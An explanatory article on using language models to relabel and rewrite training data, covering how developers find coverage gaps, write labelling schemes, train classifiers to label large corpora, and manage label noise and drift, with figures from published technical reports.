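# Relabelling and rewriting training data with language models: filling coverage gaps, and the risks of label noise and drift

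## What relabelling and rewriting are, and why they are used

Relabelling and rewriting both use one language model to change the training data of another. In relabelling, a model adds or corrects labels on existing examples without changing their text. In rewriting, a model produces a new version of an existing text in a style or format the developer has chosen. Developers use these methods because human-written text contains too little of some things a model will need, and because paying people to write or label more is slow and expensive.

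### How gaps in the data become gaps in behaviour

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Its first training stage, pretraining, starts from random parameters and uses an enormous body of text. At each position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. Pretraining takes most of the computing and supplies most of the model's knowledge. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six open models, the largest of which was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages.

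A pretrained model can continue a text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model on pairs of instructions and good responses, using much the same rule as pretraining to make the good responses more probable. Many developers also add a "mid-training" stage of more carefully selected text between pretraining and instruction tuning, and finish with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts at a task and favours the successful ones.

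Pretraining and instruction tuning both optimise an average over the training examples, so each kind of text influences the model roughly in proportion to how often it appears. On rare kinds, the model's behaviour depends on what carries over from more common ones, which can work well. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that, before any special training in Indian languages, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super model solved 72.67% of a set of school mathematics problems translated into eleven of them. After NVIDIA continued pretraining for 100 billion tokens, a tenth of them Indian-language text, the score rose to 82.49%. Scores on four other Indian-language benchmarks rose by 5 to 9 points, and English scores did not fall.

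That is a coverage gap, a kind of input or behaviour that comes up in use but is too rare in the training data. NVIDIA's before-and-after comparison can't by itself show that the Indian-language text caused the improvement, because the model was also trained on 90 billion more tokens of other data. In separate runs on a smaller model, larger shares of Indian-language text raised the scores further, though by less each time, as one would expect if that text was the cause.

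Crawling more of the web would not fill every gap, because people publish their conclusions much more often than the reasoning behind them. The K2 Team found that web text rarely shows someone planning under constraints, weighing alternatives or explaining a concept to a novice. The team hypothesises that pretraining a model on examples of such behaviour better prepares it for the later stages of training. This hypothesis guided how the team chose trillions of tokens, but it remains unconfirmed.

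### Two things to do with a text you already have

A relabelling model records properties of a training example, called attributes, without changing the text. For a forum post that explains, with digressions, how someone removed limescale from a kettle with vinegar, it might record the topic as household, the register as informal, the difficulty as easy, and the content as not harmful.

A rewriting model gets the same post with an instruction such as "Rewrite the document as a clear, step-by-step tutorial" and produces a numbered list. The wording comes from *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), whose other prompts ask for a list of frequently asked questions, a table with a question about it, or a mathematical word problem with a worked solution. The tutorial should keep the vinegar and the soaking time. The meaning has changed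 if the tutorial tells the reader to boil the vinegar when the post said to soak the kettle overnight, or if it turns "worked for me" into "always works". Translation is also a form of rewriting, in which language is the attribute that changes.

The teacher is the model that writes the labels or rewrites, and the student is the model that later trains on them. The original data is the data before relabelling or rewriting, mostly written by people.

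Running a large teacher model over every pretraining document takes too much compute, so developers often have it label a sample and then train a small classifier to imitate it on the rest. *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) did this with quality scores from Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.734. (F1 combines the share of the documents it picked that deserved picking with the share of deserving documents that it found, and a perfect score is 1.) The report then applied the classifier to all the pretraining data and kept the top 80% of English documents and the top 50% in other languages. It treated Qwen's scores as gold labels, a term that usually means labels trusted as correct because careful people made them. The F1 score therefore measures agreement with Qwen and doesn't reflect Qwen's own mistakes.

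Relabelling and rewriting both start from existing examples. *A Survey on Data Synthesis and Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, which goes "from data to data", from synthesis, which creates new examples from scratch. One practical advantage of having a source is that the output can be checked against it, which isn't possible for text generated from scratch. For its twelve main Indian languages, NVIDIA had a language model act as judge, comparing each translation with its English original and grading it from 0 to 100. NVIDIA retried translations that scored below 75 and dropped those that failed again. It concedes that the model may have scored its own translations too generously, since the same model did the translating and the judging.

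Generating examples from scratch also tends to produce repetition. The K2 Team had no large collection of programming problems to start from, and found that repeatedly asking a model for one produced much the same problem each time. So it seeded each request with a programming concept, a snippet of real code and a random combination of settings for difficulty, framing and so on. This made the problems varied, but 73% of them ended by wishing the solver "Good luck!", often with a rocket emoji. The team fixed this by removing the sign-off. It was a mild case of template collapse, in which a teacher's outputs share the same openings, endings and structure, so a model learns little more from many examples than from a few. Rewrites can have the same problem, though their sources add some variety.

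Some generated text draws on several sources, so it is neither a rewrite of one text nor written from scratch. For another part of its corpus, the K2 Team took about six million questions, retrieved eight web documents for each, and had a teacher model write a legal memorandum, a lesson plan or a piece of counterfactual reasoning that drew on those documents. This produced 3.18 trillion tokens.

### The notation

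Let X be an input and Y the output or label that goes with it. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, or how often each kind occurs in the data, and P(Y|X) is the distribution of outputs given the input. A training set comes from repeatedly drawing an input x from P(X) and then an output y from P(Y|X). In instruction tuning, x is the instruction and y is the response, while in topic labelling, x is the document and y is its topic.

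Relabelling keeps the inputs and replaces P(Y|X) with the teacher's version; call it Q(Y|X). Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, write out what the student then does when y is a whole response. For each prompt x the teacher produces a response ŷ, and training looks for the student parameters θ that maximise the average of

log p_θ(ŷ | x)

over all the pairs, where p_θ(ŷ | x) is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's response. The correct answer appears nowhere in this expression. The teacher's response stands in for it. With unlimited data and a large enough student, the maximum lies exactly where p_θ equals Q, so a perfectly successful student reproduces the teacher, mistakes and habits included.

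Labels on pretraining documents usually affect the student less directly, because it may never be trained on the labels themselves. The developer uses them to choose documents or to decide how often each appears. Relabelling then does change P(X) through these choices, and a wrong label means that the student is trained on the wrong text.

Rewriting deliberately changes P(X). Each input x becomes a new input x′, and the new inputs follow a different distribution, such as when informal posts become tutorials or English text becomes Tamil. If x had a label y and the developer carries it over, y stays correct only if the rewrite preserved whatever made it correct for x. For example, a teacher model might rewrite a comment labelled "hostile" in a formal register. If the new comment is still hostile, the pair is a useful example of a rare kind, but if the teacher removed the hostility, the pair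 trains a classifier to label polite comments as hostile. In the notation, y came from P(Y|x), but training treats it as though it came from P(Y|x′).

Plain pretraining text has no separate y, but the notation still applies. *K2-Horizon* describes a document as a dataset in which every token is "a label for the context before it". Rewriting a document therefore changes both the contexts the student sees and the labels, because the teacher, rather than a human writer, now chooses every next token. The K2 Team left most of its synthetic text unchecked, reasoning that a solution with one slip, such as 2+2=5, contains one bad label among thousands of good ones. This reasoning is sound for scattered errors but weaker for an error the teacher makes every time, because the same context then gets the same wrong label throughout the corpus.

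### From synonym swaps to trillions of tokens

Before large language models, people augmented text with hand-made rules, such as swapping in synonyms or copying and pasting spans. By 2017, researchers were also writing programs to attach rough labels to unlabelled text. In late 2022, the Self-Instruct method had a language model write new instructions from a small seed set and then answer them. In 2023, Stanford released Alpaca, a small model tuned on 52,000 examples made in much the same way. Both were closer to generating data than to rewriting it. Evol-Instruct, also from 2023, made existing instructions harder. In 2024, a method called WRAP applied rewriting to pretraining data by paraphrasing web pages in the style of Wikipedia or of questions and answers.

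By April 2026, Niklaus and colleagues were calling synthetic data "a standard component" of training, and developers' own reports support this. For relabelling, *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes an annotation system that labelled over 30 trillion tokens for educational value, field, domain and safety. The Qwen team used the labels to set the data mixture example by example, whereas earlier work had adjusted it by whole sources or domains. For rewriting, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that the company DatologyAI prepared more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the Trinity models, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text. The K2 Team did both. It labelled 7.75 billion web documents by quality, topic and format, and it used a teacher model to turn another model's mathematical reasoning into study guides (566 billion tokens)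 and dialogues (1.5 trillion). About 10 trillion of its training tokens were synthetic, out of a total of 22 trillion for most of its models.

These developers all publish their methods. The K2 Team remarks that even in open releases, the data pipeline is the part developers disclose least often, so outsiders can't measure how common the practice is across the industry. Rewritten data also spreads when developers reuse public datasets. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on a 12.5-trillion-token corpus, about 70% of which came from NVIDIA's public Nemotron collection. That collection includes a great deal of rewritten web text, so any flaws NVIDIA's teacher models left in the text also entered the new model's corpus.

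Filling gaps is one motive. The other is that good text is running out, and reading the same text again and again brings less each time. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tested rewriting as a substitute for repetition on an early version of its Kimi K2 model (no relation to K2-Horizon), and measured the results on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the scores:

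| Training text | Passes over it | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw wiki text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewrite | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten different rewrites | 1 | 28.94% |

Most of the gain came from rewriting the text once, rather than from the variety that further rewrites add. Training on one rewrite ten times brought 3.6 of the 5.2 points, though this is no more varied than training on the original ten times. The rewritten form itself seems to have helped, perhaps because it states facts more plainly. Moonshot applied the result cautiously. It rewrote each of its large knowledge collections at most twice, and it lists factual accuracy and hallucination among the problems still open.

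Relabelling and rewriting carry two risks, label noise and drift. Label noise means wrong labels in the training data, random if the errors follow no pattern and systematic if they do. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports a systematic case, in which NVIDIA's quality classifiers had been giving high scores to translated adverts and everyday chat. The team noticed this only while training an earlier model. Drift means that a training set, and the models trained on it, move away from the original data as model-written text replaces it. In its severe form, called model collapse, repeated training on model output erases rare cases. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German model built for phones, gives a small example of drift. The model's developers rewrote 83.93 billion tokens of low-rated web text as textbooks, children's textbooks and blogs, and the rewrites came to 73.33 billion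 tokens. A model trained on them did as well as models trained on text that had originally rated higher. The developers think the missing tokens were probably the repetitive, colloquial and uneducational parts, but colloquial German is much of what people type into a phone.

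## Finding out what the training data lacks

A hypothetical developer is tuning a general-purpose assistant on 20,000 question-answer pairs. Many of the questions are medical, but most of those are worded like exam questions. Only 150 pairs (0.75%) contain a medical question worded informally, as someone might type it on a phone. In a sample of questions from users of an earlier version of the assistant, about 5% are of this kind. The developer therefore sets a target of 1,000 such pairs (5% of 20,000) and needs 850 more.

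To work this out, the developer needed labels for topic and register (how formal the wording is) on every pair, and a record of what people ask. Developers often lack one or both, and methods for finding gaps differ mainly in how they make up for what is missing.

### Counting combinations

Once the examples are labelled, the developer can count them in a table with one cell for each combination of attributes. Ten topics, two registers and five languages make 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 cells, with an average of 200 examples in each. Adding four levels of difficulty makes 400 cells with an average of 50. Each new attribute multiplies the number of cells while the number of examples stays the same, so after a few more attributes most cells contain few examples, whatever the data is like.

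Bigger datasets have the same problem. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes 23.6 billion web documents, which Essential AI labelled with twelve attributes, such as subject, type of page and depth of reasoning. The main labels occur in 14.1 million different combinations, with an average of about 1,700 documents each. Documents can also have second-choice labels, and counting those raises the number of combinations to 1.2 billion, with an average of about 20 documents each.

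One solution is to look at only a few attributes at a time. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) defines combinatorial coverage, a measure from software testing, as the share of valid t-way combinations that appear in a dataset, where t is the number of attributes in each combination. For t = 2, the invented example has 20 combinations of topic and register, 50 of topic and language, and 10 of register and language. A dataset that contains 72 of these 80 has a coverage of 0.9. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses a version that finds the combinations that occur in one dataset but not in another. If the first is a sample of real use and the second is the training set, the result is a list of gaps.

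Both measures treat a combination as covered if it appears even once, so they would show no gap in the developer's data, where informal medical questions appear 150 times. A useful measure needs a minimum count, so *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) searches for combinations with too few examples. On a dataset of criminal records, it found that a classifier could do acceptably on a random test set but badly on minority groups, and that adding data for those groups helped.

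Counting examples by attribute can't reveal gaps in attributes that nobody recorded. If the developer never recorded who the patient is in each question, a table of counts can't show that parents' questions about their children are missing.

### Empty cells that do no harm

Some cells should be empty. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* gives the example of teenagers with graduate degrees. Other cells are possible but unneeded, such as formal questions about car repair in a language that none of the assistant's users speak.

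A model can also learn to produce a combination of attributes that is missing from its training data if it has seen each attribute separately. *Multilinear Latent Conditioning for Generating Unseen Attribute Combinations* (2020) tested this by training an image generator on handwritten digits with nine of the 30 attribute combinations left out. The model could still generate the missing combinations with no significant loss of accuracy. This was a small, old experiment on images, but the Indian-language scores in NVIDIA's report were already high before any special training, which suggests that language models do something similar.

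So a low count is only a hint, and the developer still has to test the model on the cell. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) describes a model trained to spot security flaws in code, where adding synthetic training examples helped with some flaws much more than others. Accuracy on passwords written directly into code, which had only 21 examples in the original data, rose from 0.60 to 0.83. Accuracy on code injection was already 0.96 and barely changed. A thin cell is worth filling if people use it and the model does badly on it. The developer in the example knows that people ask informal medical questions, but should check whether the model handles them badly before paying for 850 more.

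### Tags and taxonomies

If the examples have no labels, a language model can add them, though it may get some wrong. The developer can give the model a fixed list of labels or let it make up its own.

Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*, took the first route. They asked ChatGPT to tag the intentions behind each instruction in a collection of public instruction-tuning datasets, without giving it a list to choose from. It produced over 100,000 different tags. They dropped those with fewer than 20 uses, which left 8,541, and merged near-duplicates to get 6,587. They measured a dataset's coverage as the share of these tags that appear in it.

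To test whether coverage mattered, they trained a 13-billion-parameter model on each of several sets of 6,000 examples. The sets had the same average number of tags per example but covered different shares of the tags. Scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by GPT-4, rose with coverage overall but were roughly flat between 50% and 90% coverage. A random draw of 6,000 examples already covered 71.9% of the tags, so selecting for coverage would have improved scores little until coverage passed 90%.

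Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instructions through Data Synthesizing*, used tags to decide what to write next. They pooled about 7 million instructions, tagged them with a Qwen model, and kept the 21,378 tags used at least 100 times. They selected every instruction with a tag used fewer than 200 times, and 30% of those with a tag used between 200 and 500 times. They also added instructions that were difficult by various measures. A strong model then turned the selection into harder and more varied instructions, producing a set of about 1.5 million called Infinity Instruct Subject.

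Llama-3-8B trained on this set scored 36.2 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 35.3 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. Meta's own instruction-tuned version scored 22.9 and 20.6. Size alone doesn't explain the result, because a different set of 6.47 million examples gave only 9.1 and 3.0. But the new set also had harder instructions and a better teacher than many of its rivals, so we can't tell from these scores how much the rare tags contributed. Du and colleagues also trained on equal-sized samples of the original pool and of the selected instructions, before any rewriting. The selected instructions did only slightly better, with 6.4 against 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 3.9 against 3.5 on Arena-Hard. Even this comparison doesn't separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty. They also don't report scores on the rare topics themselves, where filling a gap should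 have the most visible effect.

Tagging can miss some kinds of question. The cut-off for rare tags removes noise, but it also removes the tag for a real kind of question if that tag is used only 19 times. Because the tags come from the data, a kind of question that is absent altogether has no tag, and a dataset can reach 100% coverage without it. Tagging can also easily miss differences in register. Unless the prompt asks about wording, a model may well tag all the medical questions "medical advice", with nothing to distinguish the 150 informal ones.

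A fixed taxonomy avoids some of this, because a person can list a category before anyone has found an example of it. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used a tool called WebOrganizer to sort web pages by 24 topics and 24 formats, which makes 576 cells. Informal medical questions would mostly fall where "Health" meets "Q&A Forum". To decide which cells were too thin, they trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures and fitted a model that predicted which mixture would do best on two benchmarks. The predicted best mixture for MMLU, a set of exam questions, had much more science, while the one for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had more tutorials and pages about hobbies. The same dataset can therefore have different gaps depending on what the model is for.

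Rebalancing the pages to suit both benchmarks raised a one-billion-parameter model's average over nine tasks from 51.6% to 54.6%. This required no new text because the pages were already in the crawl, which is a good reason to search before rewriting. Large taxonomies make this search easy. With the labels in *Essential-Web v1.0*, a filter for mathematics found 98% of the pages from a list of trusted mathematics sites while keeping only 0.5% of the sample.

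But finding pages on the right subject may not be enough. Essential AI took a model pretrained on general web text and continued training it on medical pages. It scored 29.5% on the medical part of MMLU, against 31.0% for a model that had continued on general text. The score rose to 39.2% only when the company also put the medical pages through a general quality filter. The general text had been through the same filter, so the gain depended on both subject and quality.

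### Comparing the data with real questions

Clustering needs no labels. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups the texts whose numbers are close. The developer clusters the training questions together with a sample of real ones and looks for clusters with many real questions but few training questions.

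Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, give a method that carries over to this. They sorted conversations into 500 clusters and compared how the two sources spread across them. Let p_c be the share of real questions in cluster c, and q_c the share of training questions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from one to the other is

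Σ_c p_c log(p_c / q_c)

and it is large when real questions are common in clusters where training questions are rare. If informal medical questions formed a cluster of their own in the invented example, it would contribute 0.05 × log(0.05 / 0.0075), or about 0.09 with natural logarithms. Swapping p and q gives a measure of the opposite fault, which is training data full of things people never ask. The Jensen–Shannon divergence combines the two by comparing each source with their average. Two samples of real users will also differ a little by chance, so Mehri and colleagues measured that as well, and got 0.028 for conversations about coding. A gap has to be well above that to mean anything.

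The method depends on informal medical questions forming their own cluster, but they would most likely be grouped with the formal ones, and the gap wouldn't show up in the results. Wettig and colleagues compared clusters of web pages with their own topic and format labels, using a score that is 0 if two groupings are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The clusters scored 0.46 against topic but only 0.13 against format, and using 576 clusters instead of 24 hardly changed this.

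Mehri and colleagues ran into the same problem. When they embedded the conversations directly, real and simulated users looked much alike because both were talking about the same things. The differences appeared only after they had a language model describe how each user behaved (how they phrased requests, how much background they gave, how polite they were) and embedded the descriptions instead. A developer who cares about register could do the same, but would have to run a model over every example.

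Logs record only people who already use the product, so they will contain few examples from those who gave up on the earlier assistant because it handled their questions badly.

### Starting from the model's mistakes

A developer can also grade the trained model on a test set, list its weaknesses, and write more examples of what it gets wrong, without examining the training data. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that reads text in images, calls this failure-driven synthesis, as opposed to coverage-driven synthesis, which adds examples of patterns that are rare in the data.

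A list of gaps in the training data is only useful if the model's weaknesses have been diagnosed correctly. *EvalTree* (2025) groups test questions into a tree of capabilities, from broad to narrow, and picks the branches where the model scores badly. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from rubrics, because a model can fail one question for several reasons. In these rubrics, experts have broken a good answer down into separate requirements, such as citing the right statute. *CRAFT* groups the requirements into a tree and has a teacher model write training examples for the weakest branches.

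They tested this on four small models in law and finance, with a budget of 1,000 examples each time. For comparison, they also generated examples from randomly chosen questions and from the weak branches of a tree of whole questions. The scores are averages over seven legal or six financial benchmarks:

| Model and field | Random | Whole questions | Rubric requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, law | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
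| Qwen3-8B, law | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B, law | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, finance | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, finance | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, finance | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, finance | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |

Targeting by requirement beat random choice every time, by 0.3 to 8.4 points. The larger gains are hard to dismiss, but the smaller ones could be due to chance. Gupta and colleagues measured how much the scores varied when the same trained model answered again, but not how much they would vary if the model were retrained.

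The averages also hide losses on individual tests. On one test of questions about financial tables, Qwen3-8B scored 36.5 with targeting and 48.8 with random choice, but its other scores rose enough to offset the loss. For this reason, *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* recommends two checks after each round, one on hard cases kept out of the diagnosis and one for damage elsewhere.

Work on images suggests that aiming synthetic data at the cases where a model is least certain may be no better than choosing cases at random. Dobhal and Singh (2026), in *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, trained models to outline camouflaged animals in photographs. They grouped real photographs into 75 clusters, found the clusters where the model was least certain, and aimed 1,000 synthetic images at them. Over eight training runs, this beat random choice by 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1, well within the variation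 between runs. Choosing clusters by the model's actual errors didn't help either, and targeting the clusters where it was most certain did no worse.

Dobhal and Singh argue that comparing a targeted set with a random one is unfair, because the targeted set both aims at particular gaps and concentrates the budget on a few clusters. Their remedy is a control that spreads the budget just as unevenly but favours the wrong clusters. Gupta and colleagues have no such control. Their tree of whole questions comes closest, since it also concentrates on a few branches. For Llama-3.1-8B in finance, it did no better than random, while the rubric method gained 5.9 points. So concentration alone probably doesn't explain the best results in the table, though someone should run the control on text.

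Failure-driven selection misses weaknesses that the test set doesn't cover. Gupta and colleagues consider a branch only if it has more than 30 requirements, to avoid acting on noise, so a rare skill has to appear often in the test before the method can find it. If the developer's medical test consists of exam questions, diagnosis won't reveal a weakness with informal ones.

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) observes that a model left to write its own training questions, without any diagnosis of what it lacks, tends to write too many on skills it already has. The paper's remedy is to use the model's right and wrong answers to estimate which skills it has mastered, then ask for questions on the others.

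### When the teacher imagines the user

A developer with no user logs might have the teacher model generate a list of typical user requests and use that list as the target. The training data will then match the list, and every measure of coverage will improve, whether or not real users make such requests.

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared generated test questions with real ones while building a chatbot for a university faculty in Warsaw. They had a Google tool generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and collected 322 questions from 89 students by asking what they had recently needed to know. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8. Class schedules made up 27.0% of the students' questions but 8.3% of the generated ones, while internships made up 2.2% of the students' questions and 9.7% of the generated ones. The academic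 calendar accounted for 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the generated ones.

Generating more questions would not have helped much, because a random sample of 165 generated questions already covered 93% of the categories covered by all 1,851. Kucia and Gawlik could see that the calendar category was missing only because they drew up their list of categories from the students' questions, froze it, and then applied it to both sets. A list based on the generated questions would not have included the calendar.

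Synthetic queries can also suggest gaps that don't exist. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) describes a deployed commercial search system that could use a language model to help with difficult queries. Synthetic queries of 10 to 20 words suggested that over 90% would need this help. Real queries averaged 7 words, and only 27.8% needed it.

The errors are systematic. Mehri and colleagues had 24 language models play the user in conversations about coding and writing. Even the closest was far from real users, with a divergence of 0.246 on coding, compared with 0.028 between two groups of real users. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best, rarely produced the terse, businesslike messages that people send, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that people mostly leave out. This matters for the 850 missing questions, because a teacher model asked for an informal medical question may well write "Hi!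 I've been having some really annoying headaches lately, any idea what might be going on? Thanks so much!", while the log is more likely to contain "headache 3 days worse lying down".

Seeding a generator with real examples brings its output much closer to what users write. *CASTLE* (2026) compares ways of generating queries for a new search service by their KL divergence from real users' queries. Three methods that didn't use the paper's seeds scored between 9.33 and 12.91. Seeding the generator with queries from a survey lowered this to 1.01, and seeding it with real users' queries lowered it to 0.75. The survey queries were closer still, at 0.15. A developer without logs can therefore get a fair picture of what people ask by surveying a few dozen of them.

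## Adding new labels to existing examples

The hypothetical developer could count 150 informal medical questions only because all 20,000 pairs already had topic and register labels. To add such labels, a developer writes a scheme that defines them, tests it on a few examples with gold labels, and then has a strong model apply it. The strong model can label all 20,000 pairs, but for pretraining data it labels only a sample, and the developer trains a small classifier on that sample to label the rest.

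### Writing the scheme

The labels "formal" and "informal" alone leave some cases unclear. The question "headache 3 days worse lying down" is clearly informal. The question "pt on lisinopril, BP 150/95, next step?" is just as terse, but a doctor or nurse probably typed it, and collecting more like it would do little to help patients. Unless the label definitions cover this case, two people may label it differently, and a language model may label similar questions inconsistently. The developer could define an informal question as one "worded as someone without medical training might type it", and include the clinician's message as a counterexample.

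Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA wrote a scheme like this for human raters in *HELPSTEER*. Raters score chatbot responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the scheme describes every level of each attribute. For example, a response gets 3 for complexity if someone studying the subject at university could have written it but an average adult couldn't. The guidelines also distinguish verbosity from length, which raters are likely to confuse, so two responses of the same length can get different verbosity ratings. If someone asks a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, while a "yes" that restates the question and explains itself is verbose.

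*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt to have a language model score web pages for harm, from 0 (suitable for everyone, including children) to 5 (hate speech, threats or instructions for crimes). Mild swearing scores 1, a stereotype or a brief mention of self-harm scores 3, and strong slurs or conspiracy theories score 4. The model gives the highest score that applies, without adding up points, and a short reason such as "hate speech" or "financial advice". In the prompt's worked example, a sentence calling for the overthrow of a corrupt government scores 4 for "illegal activity".

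This scheme puts very different things on one scale. Mild medical advice without a disclaimer and a minor personal insult both score 2. Many answers in the developer's medical data would count as slightly unsafe. The score alone wouldn't show why, but the reason given with it helps. Maini and colleagues also believe that asking for a reason improves the scores, but their prompt has the model write the score first, so the reason can't influence it.

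### Trying it out

NVIDIA hired about 200 annotators through the data-labelling company Scale AI. The annotators took a training course and then a test in which they rated 35 responses. At least two people reviewed each rating, and NVIDIA ran its own checks before finalising the set of 37,120 rated responses.

Language models used for labelling also need to be tested. Maini and colleagues tried small open models on 128 random web pages. The Llama models got the answer format wrong about a quarter of the time. The researchers fixed this by starting the answer for the model, but that left it no room to reason first. The Llama models were also far too strict, often giving 4 or 5 to pages that human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had scored 0. One gave a 4 to a light-hearted article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing a "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure",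 apparently because the article joked about the sun as a glowing ball of radiation. A small Qwen model gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartens, citing "illegal activity". The researchers chose a larger Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters.

A random pilot like this is good at exposing false alarms because most web pages are harmless, but it contains so few harmful pages that it is much worse at exposing harm the model misses. The hypothetical developer has the same problem, because a random 200 of the 20,000 pairs would contain only one or two informal medical questions (200 × 0.75% = 1.5), too few to show whether the model recognises them. The pilot should therefore include extra examples that are likely to be of the rare kind, which the developer might find by searching for short questions that mention symptoms.

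The pilot also depends on the source of its gold labels. Maini and colleagues treated GPT-4o-mini's scores as correct when they compared classifiers, so their results, like the quality scores in the Trillion report, measure agreement with another model.

### From a sample to the whole set

GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. To train the small classifiers, Maini and colleagues combined 30,000 FineWeb pages with 9,000 examples from more toxic sources: the anonymous forum 4chan, a collection of toxic online comments, and a dataset of machine-generated hate speech. Without these examples, the training data would have contained little seriously harmful text.

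The small classifiers were embedding models with an extra layer that outputs one of the six scores. Because most pages score 0, a classifier can do well in training by giving nearly everything a 0. To counter this, the researchers gave mistakes on unsafe pages more weight, 100 times more in the larger classifiers. A heavier weight makes the classifier catch more harmful pages but lowers its overall accuracy. The researchers also split long pages into chunks and used the highest score of any chunk, so one bad paragraph was enough to flag a page.

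The final score was the higher of two scores, one from a small embedding classifier and one from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table compares this with the alternatives. Recall is the share of pages flagged by GPT-4o-mini that the classifier also flagged, measured first for scores of at least 1 and then for scores of at least 3. The F1 score is averaged over all six possible scores.

| Classifier | Recall, 1 or more | Recall, 3 or more | F1 |
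|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 0.03 | 0.09 | – |
| Llama Guard | 0.10 | 0.26 | – |
| Small embedding classifier | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Larger embedding classifier | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Higher of small embedding and Qwen | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

Taking the higher score helps catch unsafe pages because the combination misses a page only if both classifiers do. The embedding classifier misses 22.5% of the unsafe pages and Qwen misses 10.6%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both miss only 2.4% of these pages, but they both miss 4.6%, so they tend to fail on the same pages. Taking the higher score also produces more false alarms, since either classifier can cause one. The combination gives too many harmless pages a score above 0, and its F1 is lower than that of the embedding classifier alone.

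Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, has very low recall here partly because it uses different definitions. Meta built it to catch harmful requests and responses in chats, not to flag mild swearing or medical advice without a disclaimer. Before relying on labels from a ready-made classifier, a developer should check how well its labelling scheme fits their own.

### What labels are for

Filtering is the simplest use of the new labels. Developers keep the examples with the labels they want and drop the rest, as the Trillion team did with quality scores.

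A developer can also keep every example and change how often each kind appears in training. To raise the 150 informal medical questions to 5% of what the student sees, the developer would show each one about seven times as often as any other pair. This is free and needs no new text, but the student still sees only 150 different questions, so it may learn their particular wording more than how to read terse questions in general.

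The developer can also use labels to choose which examples to rewrite. It has many medical questions worded like exam questions, each with an answer. It can find these by their topic and register labels, then use a teacher model to reword the questions informally.

How readily the classifier should flag pages depends on whether the developer will remove them or rewrite them. A false alarm loses a good page if flagged pages are removed, but most of the content should survive if they are rewritten, although the rewriting wastes some computing and might add a needless warning to a page about Christmas worksheets. It therefore makes sense for a project that rewrites to accept more false alarms in return for missing less, as Maini and colleagues did.

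### Putting the label in the training text

Labels can also go into the training text itself, next to the examples they describe. This is called conditioning. The student learns which kind of text goes with which label, and a user can later request the label they want. In the notation from before, ordinary instruction tuning maximises the average of log p_θ(y | x), where x is the instruction and y the response. With a label a, it becomes

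log p_θ(y | x, a)

and the developer chooses a when the model is in use. Bad responses then become useful, because the student learns them as examples of what to write when the label is low.

SteerLM, which NVIDIA researchers introduced in 2023, is an early example for chatbots. It has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict people's ratings of a response on several attributes.
2. Use that model to label a larger set of instructions and responses.
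3. Train the student to produce each response given both the instruction and the labels.
4. Sample new responses from the student, keep good and varied ones, and train on those as well.

Wang and colleagues collected the HelpSteer ratings for the first step. They considered using GPT-4's ratings, as others were doing, but nobody had checked those well enough against human ratings, and OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to build competing models. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model to predict the five HelpSteer attributes and four from Open Assistant (quality, humour, toxicity and creativity), a public set of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. They used this model to label the Open Assistant conversations, then trained Llama 2 70B on the labelled conversations. They skipped the fourth step because it gained them very little.

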